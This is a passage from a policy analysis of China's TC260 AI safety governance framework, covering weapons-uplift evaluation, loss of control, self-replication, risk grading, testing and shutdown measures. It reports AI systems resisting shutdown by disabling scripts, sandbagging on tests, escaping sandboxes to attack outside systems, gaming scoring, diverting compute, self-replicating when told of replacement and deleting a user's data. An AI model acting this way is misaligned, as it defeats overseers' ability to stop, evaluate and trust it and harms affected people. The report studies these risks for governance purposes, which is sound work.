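| Filtering data before training | Exclusion of sensitive weapons data |
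| Further training, for example to refuse dangerous requests | None specific to weapons |
| Monitoring | Tracing of end use |
| Access control | Limits on services and features |
| Evaluation before deployment | None specific to weapons; general testing by risk level |

Evaluation is the most serious omission, because it guides the other safeguards. GovAI describes pre-deployment evaluations as a basis for deciding under what conditions to release a model and how to design its safeguards. Without an evaluation, a developer has to guess how strict its filters and access rules should be.

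### What a weapons assessment would need

Assessing whether a model helps people build weapons requires a threat scenario, a baseline without AI, a measure of the added help and a level of help that triggers action.

The scenario specifies who wants which weapon and where they might get stuck. Several people working on biological risks mentioned Aum Shinrikyo to The Irish Times, the cult that released sarin nerve gas on three Tokyo rail lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. An assessor could ask whether a similar group with less expertise could now get as far with a chatbot. TC260's framework includes some elements of such a scenario, but does not combine them into a case that someone could test. Version 1.0 names non-experts and four steps, and version 2.0 adds terrorists and a route through search.

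The baseline is what the same people could do with textbooks, ordinary search engines and their own skills. Without this baseline, an assessor might count freely available information as help from the model. TC260 implies such a comparison when it writes in version 1.0 that AI reduces the skill people need, but it does not ask anyone to make one.

The added help, often called "uplift", is the difference between the results with and without the model. In a simple trial, one group of novices attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model, and another group attempts it without. If *p*₁ is the share who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If 5 novices in 100 succeed with the model and 1 in 100 without it, the uplift is only four percentage points, but the success rate is five times as high. The assessor has to decide which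 figure matters more, and needs a large trial to measure such low success rates reliably.

Help with one step may also add little to the overall chance of producing a weapon. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of finding a workable design and, if it does, a 1% chance of producing the weapon. Its overall chance is 0.2%. If AI raises the chance of finding a workable design to 80%, the overall chance quadruples to 0.8% but is still small, because production remains the main obstacle. In 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, similarly found that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*.

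According to The Straits Times, Stanford biosecurity expert David Relman described a chatbot that explained in detail how to make a pathogen drug-resistant and use it against public transport passengers. The chatbot later received additional safeguards and might now pass a content test, but only a capability assessment could show how much the original answer would have helped someone without laboratory training.

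Finally, the developer needs to decide in advance what result would make it restrict or withhold a model. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an international safety report which found that several frontier laboratories had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Version 1.0 has no comparable trigger for restricting a model over weapons risks.

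### Does other Chinese law fill the gap?

The Biosecurity Law and export-control rules bind people who handle dangerous agents, equipment and technology. Both matter because anyone who gets a weapon design from a chatbot still needs materials and a laboratory. But a legal duty to assess a model would have to fall on its developer, who may never handle a pathogen or sell laboratory equipment. The framework does not specify whether any provision of the law or the rules applies to such a developer. Answering that would require examining the statutes themselves, so this report leaves the question open.

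The only measure above that links the framework to these rules is version 1.0's recommendation to comply with export controls when providing models and algorithms abroad. TC260 evidently expected those controls to apply to at least some AI models. The recommendation only refers developers to requirements that exist elsewhere, so it creates no new duty. It also concerns foreign recipients, so it does not address a person in China who asks a Chinese chatbot for help with a weapon.

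Open-weight models raise a further problem because a Chinese developer that publishes a model's parameters online makes them available worldwide, without choosing a buyer or asking about the end use. TC260 does not say in the recommendation whether this counts as providing a model abroad. If it does, export control could affect a large part of the Chinese industry, but developers would still need a way to tell which models were dangerous enough to control.

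International law does not provide a test either, at least for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and a verification system, but Sofi notes that it cannot compel a private AI company to submit its evaluations for outside review or to consult the OPCW's technical secretariat before deploying a new model. In March 2026, the OPCW reported that AI tools were already helping researchers find chemical pathways faster and with less expertise.

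## How does the framework treat loss of control and self-replication?

TC260 has warned since Framework 1.0 that AI might one day escape human control and copy itself. Version 3.0 also lists, as flaws of existing models, some behaviours that could lead to loss of control, such as taking permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions. The list does not include self-replication, even though researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that AI systems built on two freely available models could copy themselves.

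### Versions 1.0 and 2.0: a danger for the future

TC260 covers loss of control and self-replication in clause 3.2.4(c) of version 1.0, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It warns that AI might acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. TC260 does not explain how these developments are connected. One plausible link is that a system with its own computing power could run copies of itself, which would keep working after someone switched off the original.

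None of the other items in the list requires self-awareness. A computer worm spreads from machine to machine without being aware of anything, and an AI agent could acquire resources because they help it finish a task. By including self-awareness, TC260 made the scenario sound more remote than it needed to. A reader who doubts that machines will ever be conscious could easily dismiss the rest of the list too.

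In version 2.0, TC260 kept the whole scenario and added an event that would precede it, a sudden and unexpected "leap" (跃迁) in the intelligence of AI. According to the clause, which Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes in Chinese and English, such a leap cannot be ruled out, and AI might then acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Jiang's summary of version 2.0 lists this clause among the new derivative risks, along with falling demand for labour and strain on electricity, land and water.

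A sudden leap would make the danger much harder to prepare for. If AI improves gradually, developers can find a dangerous tendency in a weaker model and correct it before they build a stronger one. After a leap, tests of the previous model would reveal little about the new one. The clause gives no cause for the leap and no way to recognise that one has begun.

The English translation makes the scenario look more fully reasoned than the Chinese does. In English, the leap enables AI to acquire resources, replicate and become self-aware, which could then "drive" it to seek power. In Chinese, TC260 mostly lists these events one after another.

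Version 2.0 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). Under it, TC260 calls for strictly preventing loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, so that AI always remains under human control. This gave the subject more prominence than in version 1.0, where it came last among the ethical risks. Sheehan and Singer note that a new appendix on trustworthy AI also puts human control first.

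### The "breaking loose" commentary

The CAC later published an expert commentary on its website that linked the new principle to threats to human survival. The commentary also mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, which does not name the commentary's author.

There are two likely candidates, and the evidence does not settle which of them wrote it. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a commentary on version 2.0 on the CAC's website, which fits the place of publication. Jiang also cites a commentary by Hong Yanqing, whose explanation of the principle closely matches the one in the Reuters report. The similar wording is weak evidence, though, because the principle itself mentions human survival and development, and any commentator might have repeated those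 words.

Wang and Hong both read a good deal into version 2.0. Wang called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong wrote, in Sheehan and Singer's translation, that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. The CAC was evidently comfortable with Wang's reading, since it published his commentary, but publication on its website does not make the commentary a statement of policy.

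Other Chinese experts considered the danger less urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

### The two meanings of *shikong*

In the Tsinghua CISS glossary, Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, distinguishes the weaker sense of *shikong* from the stronger one. He found no established definition of the word in Chinese writing about AI.

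An agent can overstep its task without anyone losing control of it in the more serious sense. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports an example from Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, whose student asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability in a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, and the student lost all the data on it. The failure was serious, but nothing in Xu's account suggests that the student was unable to stop the agent.

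Li combines both meanings, defining an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. An agent that books the wrong train ticket would therefore count. The definition is too broad for deciding which models are dangerous, but it reflects how loosely Chinese writers use the term.

He also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group or individuals. Under the "overall control" test, the state must help organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions, as well as finance, train or equip it. Under the stricter "effective control" test, the state must have given direct orders for the particular acts.

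Neither the effective control test nor the overall control test transfers well to AI. People use agents so that they don't have to order every step, so most ordinary use would fail the effective control test. The overall control test is closer to how people delegate work, but an operator could train, equip and direct a system and still be unable to stop it. For severe risks, the ability to stop and correct the system matters most, and neither test measures that directly.

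A scale may describe loss of control better than a two-way division. A report in *All Governances Papers*, a catalogue from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. This scale can include events that are worse than a deleted hard drive but much less serious than humanity permanently losing control.

### Version 3.0: a flaw of existing models

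In clause 2.1.1(d) of version 3.0, headed "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), TC260 writes that a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections to complete a task or goal. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

TC260 classifies the unauthorised acquisition of resources as an inherent risk, in the same group as hallucination, and considers such flaws unavoidable. Earlier versions of the framework described it as part of a future struggle for control. The framework therefore now treats it as a defect that developers should expect in their current models.

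TC260 also explains the behaviour differently in the new clause, where a model breaks rules because doing so helps it complete its task. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, AI becomes self-aware and seeks power. The new explanation is more useful because developers can test for the behaviour without having to decide whether the model is conscious. They can give the model a task that is very hard to complete within the rules and see what it does.

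A special box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" (非预期自主行为) follows the clause. In it, TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour, without naming any company or model:

- After an instruction to shut down, some models kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
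- To raise their test scores, models broke out of isolation and entered real external systems.

The third example resembles a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Investigators from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had exchanged information through an unapproved channel and looked for ways to fool or change the scoring program, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026). National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* adds that the developer did not notice until one of the targets began to track the attack.

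Chinese models have shown similar behaviour on a smaller scale. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* reports that researchers developing an agent linked to Alibaba found it had connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it. The Alibaba case fairly closely matches the unauthorised use of resources described in TC260's clause.

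These cases show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. For The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, replicated themselves or tested their limits. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to expose failures. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown.

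TC260 does not report in its box how often a model refused to shut down, or whether the researchers had told the model to finish the task at all costs. The box works as a warning, but a developer could not use it to judge how likely its own model is to behave this way.

TC260 writes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations (安全评测有效性), along with people's ability to control and interrupt a system. The effect on evaluations would matter for any compulsory test, because a low score for dangerous abilities could mean either that the model lacks them or that it recognised the test and deliberately performed worse. An assessor would have to make the test hard to recognise, or check whether the model performs differently when it appears to be in normal use.

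### Attacks that agents start themselves

Clause 2.2.3(c) covers agents that start a cyberattack without a human attacker. In TC260's scenario, an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack on its own and attacks an information system. In serious cases, TC260 expects large-scale incidents without warning.

Ordinary safeguards against misuse, such as screening users' requests for malicious purposes, would not catch this, because the user may have asked for something harmless. A provider would have to watch what the agent does and be able to stop it before an attack spreads.

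The second box explains how a reasoning error can become an attack. Models have become much better at writing code and planning long tasks, and users give agents network access and the power to run programs and change files. If isolation, live monitoring and limits on behaviour are too weak, TC260 writes, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

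TC260's reference to an "intention to attack" (攻击意图) may suggest more hostility than there is. In the July incident, the agents attacked as a way to get a better score. But the victim suffers the same damage whatever the motive, and an agent that attacks only when attacking is useful may be harder to predict than one that is always hostile.

Some Chinese security specialists are more worried about people who mislead agents. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, told the conference where Xu spoke that he never worries about how bad an agent is. He said agents are clever but naive, and that attackers can use their tools and databases as stepping stones, China Youth Daily reports. TC260 covers that danger separately, in clauses on hijacked goals and poisoned tools. A defence against planted instructions would do little to stop an agent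 that breaks the rules without outside influence.

Even the July intrusion was far from a complete loss of human control. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, cited by Lianhe Zaobao, reserves the term "full loss of control" for cases where people would find it extremely difficult or impossible to regain control. The report judged that AI at the time lacked the full set of abilities for this, and that the risk depends on a system's abilities, its tendency to act against people's wishes and the environment in which it operates. The July incident came later but does not overturn that judgement, because OpenAI was able to isolate the models involved afterwards.

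### Recursive self-improvement

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks people to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what they can foresee and control.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build and improve successive generations of more powerful AI, at increasing speed. National Law Review cites some signs that it has begun. One leading developer reported that AI was writing more than 80% of its new code by May 2026, and that by August its model was leading 26% of its in-house research and development. These figures are the company's own, and they describe AI doing only part of the work of building its successors.

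This is a possible cause of the unexplained leap in version 2.0. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, progress could become too fast for regulators, or even developers, to follow. Flaws could also accumulate. National Law Review cites one laboratory's warning that misaligned behaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

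Chinese experts had warned about loss of control before TC260 put it in the framework. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning warned attendees that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on AI that April. Yet the loss-of-control clause in version 2.0, published two months after the conference, does not mention recursive self-improvement.

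In version 3.0, TC260 raises recursive self-improvement in the preface but not in the clauses on inherent risks, agents or cyberattack. TC260 pairs its countermeasures with the risks it has classified, so the framework has no countermeasure specifically for recursive self-improvement unless the derivative risks include it.

A speaker at the October 2026 computing conference suggested what a concrete rule might look like. According to China Youth Daily, the speaker proposed four limits:

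- AI may plan on its own but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources but not expand them by itself.
- It may use tools but not extend its own permissions.

The second limit would presumably require a person to approve each new version of a self-improving system. This is clearer than a general call for vigilance, but approval is useful only if the person can understand what has changed. Understanding the changes will become harder as AI does more of the research.

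### Which meaning does each clause address?

TC260 rewrote its principle on loss of control for version 3.0. It now lists agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控) as the first risk, whereas version 2.0 referred to threats to human survival. It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The principle still includes the promise to keep AI always under human control, but human survival now appears in a separate principle on tolerance and safety.

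The table sorts the main passages by the meaning that fits them best.

| Version | Passage | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Loss of control" among malfunctions in fields such as self-driving | A system fails or oversteps |
| 1.0 | Clause 3.2.4(c), on AI that seizes control | People lose control of AI |
| 2.0 | Principle on preventing loss of control | People lose control of AI |
| 2.0 | Clause on a leap in intelligence and self-replication | People lose control of AI |
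| 3.0 | Preface, on recursive self-improvement | People lose control of AI |
| 3.0 | Principle on preventing loss of control | Both |
| 3.0 | Clause 2.1.1(d) and the first box | A system oversteps, in ways that also weaken human control |
| 3.0 | Clause 2.2.3(c) and the second box | A system oversteps, possibly with large-scale harm |

A search of version 3.0 for the word *shikong* alone would miss two of the more serious passages, the one on recursive self-improvement and the one that introduces the classification of risks. The latter describes the larger danger as "escape from human control" (脱离人类控制). In the clauses on embodied AI, TC260 uses *shikong* for a single machine in a group of robots or vehicles.

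Clause 2.1.1(d) is the most important of these passages because it connects the two meanings. Most oversteps are recoverable because someone notices the problem and stops the agent. That becomes harder if the agent deceives evaluators or resists shutdown. A model that did both reliably would be much closer to the scenario in version 1.0, even if it did so only to finish its task.

The passages compared here do not show whether version 3.0 still mentions self-replication. If it does, the old clause is most likely in section 2.3, which covers derivative risks, because TC260 still lists escape from human control as a possible derivative risk. Self-replication does not appear in clause 2.1.1(d) or in the first box. If TC260 has kept it, it probably presents self-replication as a more distant danger than the behaviour it attributes to existing models.

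### The Fudan self-replication experiments

Some evidence suggests that AI self-replication is no longer a distant prospect. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* in December 2024, three months after TC260 first listed the risk. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

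The researchers put each model into an agent program that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. They told each system to replicate itself and left it to work without human help. A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate, working copy of itself. The Llama system succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen system in 90%.

To make such a copy, an agent has to find the model's parameters and the software that runs them, copy both, start the copy and check that it works. These steps are routine for an experienced programmer, but the result is notable because the systems completed all of them on their own, using models that anyone could download.

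Pan and colleagues extended the work in March 2025, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Of the 32 systems they tested, 11 could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The AZB describes one case in which a system based on the same Qwen model copied itself to another computing environment after receiving information that it could be replaced. The researchers also saw systems develop strategies to avoid shutdown.

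Critics object that the researchers gave the models tools and instructions to replicate themselves. This is a strong objection to any claim that the systems "wanted" to escape. Of the three factors in the International AI Safety Report (ability, tendency and environment), the 2024 experiment measured only ability, because the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them a favourable environment.

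But the ability to self-replicate matters even if models have no tendency to do it, because a malicious person could give the same instruction. The objection is also weaker for the system that learned it could be replaced, since it seems to have copied itself without a direct order. That case is still weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the situation and the news of a replacement was a strong hint.

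Copying is also much easier than surviving outside the laboratory. An escaped system would have to avoid detection and keep a steady supply of computing power, which for a model with about 70 billion parameters means expensive hardware. An agent that runs on a closed model usually sends its requests to the developer's servers and has no access to the parameters, so it would also have to steal them before it could copy itself. People have already distributed the parameters of open-weight models widely, so the added danger comes from copies that run without anyone in charge.

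Chinese researchers have continued to study the problem, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions technical work on quantifying self-replication by agents. Outside experts disagree somewhat about how alarming they find the wider evidence from Chinese models. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters that the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape are present. According to The Straits Times, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research did not consider the examples particularly dangerous at current levels of ability, but expected misbehaviour to become more competent and harder to respond to as agents improve.

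TC260 published version 2.0 about six months after the second Fudan study, so it had time to take the results into account, but it still described self-replication as something AI might do in the future. It was reasonable to describe a struggle for control between AI and humanity that way, but the description was already out of date on whether an AI system can copy itself. The Fudan experiments also showed that a university team could test for this ability, so a developer with far more resources could test its own models before releasing them.

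## What does the framework ask developers and regulators to do about severe risks?

TC260 asks developers to test their models, service providers to monitor them, and regulators to grade risks, prepare for emergencies and run supervised trials. The same procedures cover both a biased answer and an AI system that escapes human control. In version 1.0, TC260 describes some of the procedures in detail, but does not specify which dangerous abilities a developer should look for or which test results should stop a release.

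### The grading scheme

TC260 wants safety measures to be proportionate to the risk. Version 1.0 contains only a proposal to grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses. In an appendix to version 2.0, TC260 set out a scheme with three criteria, and TC260 names the same three in the principles of version 3.0. Roughly, they mean:

- Application scenario: where people use the system, and therefore what a failure could damage.
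- Level of intelligence: how capable the system is and how much it does on its own.
- Scale of use: how many people or organisations use it.

The assessor then gives the risk one of five grades, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

In version 3.0, TC260 sets the general rule that measures should match the grade, but it seems to leave much of the detail to others. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 called on sector regulators to adopt the scheme and adapt it to their own fields. OhmyNews describes a similar arrangement in version 3.0, with detailed rules for each industry. A health regulator and a transport regulator could therefore attach different duties to the same grade. The title of TC260's planned national standard on grading, as SESEC gives it, refers to AI applications rather than models.

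In *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* (2026), a compliance guide on the legal publishing site Mondaq, Chinese lawyers suggest how duties could be matched to grades. They propose four levels for the agents a company uses. The lowest includes agents that only summarise documents, and the highest includes those that make payments, suggest medical treatment or change production systems. For the top two levels, they recommend stricter approval, more testing before launch and continuous monitoring. This is private advice from before version 3.0, but a company can act on it more easily than on the names of five grades.

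### Grading two invented systems

Two invented systems show how much the three criteria leave to the assessor. The scores and grades here are the author's own, not TC260's.

One system is a chatbot that an online retailer runs to answer questions about deliveries. It can look up orders but not issue refunds, and it has 20 million users. The other is an open-weight agent that plans biology experiments and sends commands to laboratory robots and incubators. Its developer knows of 40 laboratories that use it. The table scores each criterion from 1 to 5, to match the five grades.

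| Criterion | Retail chatbot | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 1 (orders and returns) | 5 (experiments that could involve dangerous pathogens) |
| Level of intelligence | 2 (answers questions and looks up orders) | 4 (plans and carries out long tasks) |
| Scale of use | 4 (20 million users) | 1 (40 known laboratories) |
| Average score | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 |

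Averaging the scores makes the chatbot a moderate risk and the agent a considerable one, only one grade higher. Using the highest score instead raises each system by two grades, which makes the agent an extremely serious risk but also makes the chatbot a major risk just because it is popular. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a formula for combining the criteria, and Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

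The laboratory agent's score for application scenario is also open to dispute. If its developer intends it for routine food-safety tests and scores the scenario as 2, the agent's average falls to 2.3, the same as the chatbot's, although its capabilities have not changed. A grade based on intended use can therefore fail to reflect the danger of misuse.

Scale of use is an awkward criterion for severe risks, because one group with a dangerous pathogen could kill very many people. It is also hard to measure for an open-weight model, since the developer cannot count the copies. Having the agent ask a person to approve each experiment would justify a lower grade, but anyone who downloads the agent could remove that safeguard.

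The author would grade the chatbot as moderate and the agent as major, because the harm the agent could do matters more than its small number of users. If the agent could carry out the difficult steps in producing a dangerous pathogen, its risk would be extremely serious, but someone would have to test for that ability before grading the system.

### Who should act, and when

The table below sets out the main general measures. In the last column, test reports, emergency plans and emergency drills come from version 1.0 of TC260's framework. The other entries are the author's suggestions for what a company or regulator could show an outsider.

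| Measure | Who acts | When | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (1.0) | Developers | Regularly | Test plan, results and report |
| Monitoring (1.0) | Service providers | Continuously | Record of alerts and responses |
| Incident reporting (1.0) | Service providers | Promptly | Dated reports to the authorities |
| Emergency response (1.0) | No particular body, but with developers and providers | Plans and drills in advance | Emergency plan and drill records |
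| Interruption (2.0) | Whoever operates the system, presumably | In "extreme situations" | A timed shutdown drill |
| Registration (1.0) | Presumably a regulator | Above "a certain threshold" or in specific industries | An entry in a register |
| Regulatory sandbox (3.0) | Regulators and the companies they admit | During a trial | Entry terms, results and exit decision |
| Shared rules on catastrophic risk (3.0) | No body named in the principles | No date in the principles | Published rules |

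### Testing

In version 1.0, TC260 describes testing more fully than the other measures. It tells developers to define the aims and scope of their tests and to build varied test data that covers all kinds of uses. They can test by hand, automatically or both, and should use techniques such as sandbox simulation. They should then write a detailed report that analyses the problems and proposes improvements.

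This is sensible advice, but a developer could follow all of it by testing only for bias and invented facts. TC260 does not tell developers to check whether a model can help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or replicate itself. It also does not say who should receive the report.

The timing is also loose, because "regularly" does not necessarily mean before release. The closest thing to a pre-release check is the advice to evaluate whether a product is ready, based on the legal and risk-management requirements of its target market. If those requirements don't cover severe risks, a developer can judge a product ready without considering such risks.

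In version 2.0, TC260 called for an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer consider this a notable recommendation, but point out that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature in China and elsewhere. They also judge that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States in late 2025.

The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped draft version 3.0. Li Yangchun, a deputy institute head there, described a more ambitious approach to testing. He told CCTV News that the content and scope of tests should change with the technology, and that testing should run through the whole process. Under this approach, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

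Li spoke as if this system already existed. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, whose centre also worked on version 3.0, said that China still urgently needed regular specialist testing. Li was probably describing the intended system, while Wang was describing the current situation. Outside checks would add a lot if testers could examine dangerous abilities, but Li mentioned no such tests in his quoted remarks.

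### Monitoring and incident reports

Under version 1.0, service providers should monitor running systems for risks in real time. Their contracts should also allow them to act against misuse or end the service early. This makes sense for a chatbot because the provider can see suspicious requests and close the user's account.

It is less useful for loss of control, because the dangerous behaviour may start before a public service exists. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal OpenAI test. The version 1.0 guidelines for developers cover the security of the training environment, but not the monitoring of a model's behaviour during developers' own tests.

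The advice on reporting has a similar gap. TC260 asks service providers to "promptly" report to the authorities any incidents and vulnerabilities they detect while operating AI systems. It sets no deadline in hours and does not distinguish a catastrophic near miss from an ordinary software fault. A developer that caught an unreleased model deceiving its evaluators could reasonably conclude that the advice did not apply.

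TC260 also proposes a wider mechanism through which developers and others would share information about risks and threats. Geopolitechs lists shared risk databases among the measures in version 2.0. Such a database could help one laboratory recognise a failure that another had already seen, if companies were willing to report embarrassing results.

Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News that industry groups could collect examples of good AI safety governance and share incidents and warnings with users and security companies. This would work best for ordinary vulnerabilities. Full details of a method for getting weapons advice out of a model would be dangerous to share so widely, and TC260's reporting advice in version 1.0 does not cover that problem.

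### Stopping a system

Version 1.0 has little on how to stop an AI system that resists control. The only technical measure TC260 lists for "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" is that systems in key sectors, such as government, critical infrastructure and public safety, should have efficient emergency management and control. This measure would not necessarily cover an experimental model in a company's laboratory, although a model that tries to seize control could well start there.

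The framework also gives advice that helps with ordinary failures. Developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a commercial product, and users in key sectors should be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods. A hospital that follows this advice could shut down a faulty system and keep treating patients.

In version 2.0, TC260 added "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer. A circuit breaker normally stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, such as a maximum number of outgoing connections. One-click control lets a person stop the system immediately. Both measures directly address loss of control and are fairly easy to test.

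A convincing shutdown test would stop an agent in the middle of a task it has strong reasons to finish. The assessor would measure how long the shutdown took and check whether any process was still running or could restart the agent. Version 3.0 includes reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, so the controls should also be on a separate system that the agent cannot change.

No such switch works on every copy of an open-weight model, so for these models, deciding whether to release them matters much more than being able to interrupt them.

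Emergency plans are a further precaution in case a shutdown fails or comes too late. In version 1.0, TC260 calls for plans, drills and quick handling of incidents. The lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to plan separately for agent failures, because these need a different response from traditional cybersecurity incidents. For example, an agent might repeat a failed action until it overloads a system, or set off errors in other agents. The lawyers recommend starting with an existing Chinese guide on emergency response for generative AI services.

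### Registration above a threshold

In Version 1.0, TC260 proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, or that are used in specific industries. These systems would have to be capable of protecting safety throughout their life, from design to maintenance. The proposal resembles frontier regulation elsewhere.

To apply this, a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. "Computing capacity" could mean the computation used to train a model or the hardware that runs it. Reasoning capacity would need a separate test. The regulator would also have to decide whether to require registration before training, before release or after release. Registration before training would give it time to ask for tests, whereas registration after release would be too late for an open-weight model.

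TC260 settles none of this in version 1.0. Geopolitechs's short list of the governance measures in version 2.0 includes grading by sector and evaluation systems, but not registration. TC260 may have shifted its emphasis from a single threshold to risk grades, though a short summary is not strong evidence that it dropped registration.

### Regulatory sandboxes and shared rules

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can use a new technology under relaxed or special rules. It differs from a technical sandbox, which isolates software from other systems. Version 1.0 mentions only technical sandboxes. TC260 recommends regulatory sandboxes in the principles of version 3.0 and devotes a section to making them "flexible, dynamic, and controllable".

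TC260 intends sandboxes partly to help innovation by leaving room to make and correct mistakes. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 provides for entry criteria in each field and conditions for exempting participants from liability. An exemption could make companies more willing to show regulators their failures, but it could also encourage carelessness if regulators grant it too easily.

For severe risks, a sandbox is useful only if mistakes in it are recoverable. A trial of the invented laboratory agent could involve one laboratory, harmless bacteria and a person who approves every experiment. The regulator could require the developer to keep the parameters private until the trial ends. If the developer had already published them, people outside the trial could use the agent without these limits. TC260 pairs sandboxes with a promise to hold a strict safety "bottom line". That promise would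 be a good reason to exclude such a release.

As a longer-term aim, TC260 also wants active research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. In its principle on cooperation, it names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for aligning countries' governance rules and technical standards. Shared rules could eventually specify which tests developers should run and when they should stop. For now, the commitment is only to study the subject, which a government could do without changing what any developer does.

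### Human control in the trustworthy-AI appendix

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 both have an appendix of basic principles for trustworthy AI. The 2.0 appendix, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, requires that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". It calls for a control system at "critical stages" to ensure this.

In his commentary on version 2.0, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reports. The quoted principle helps only if someone has identified the critical stages. A bank might require human approval for payments, while a frontier developer would have to consider whether to require it for a new training run or a model's access to the internet.

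Supervisors also have to be able to use their final authority in practice. If an agent takes thousands of actions an hour, a supervisor with the right to reject each one can still miss one they should have stopped.

### The life of an agent

Version 3.0 makes human control more concrete for agents. TC260's appendix on managing their risks covers an agent from creation to retirement. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, in which an employer hires people, gives them authority, approves important decisions and closes their accounts when they leave.

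The table applies this to the invented laboratory agent. The examples are the author's.

| Stage | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Unique identity | Each copy has its own account, so staff know which one used a robot |
| Access | Least privilege | The agent can run approved experiments but cannot order genetic material |
| Operation | Human approval of high-risk actions | A biologist approves any work with a new organism |
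| Retirement | Withdrawal of credentials and removal of leftover processes | The laboratory cancels the agent's access and checks for programs still running |

A **unique identity** helps people trace an action to a particular agent. China already had a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and OhmyNews explains that version 3.0 of the framework extends this to the agent's whole life cycle. Identity does little on its own to prevent harm, but other controls depend on it. For example, a company cannot withdraw one agent's permissions if ten agents share an account.

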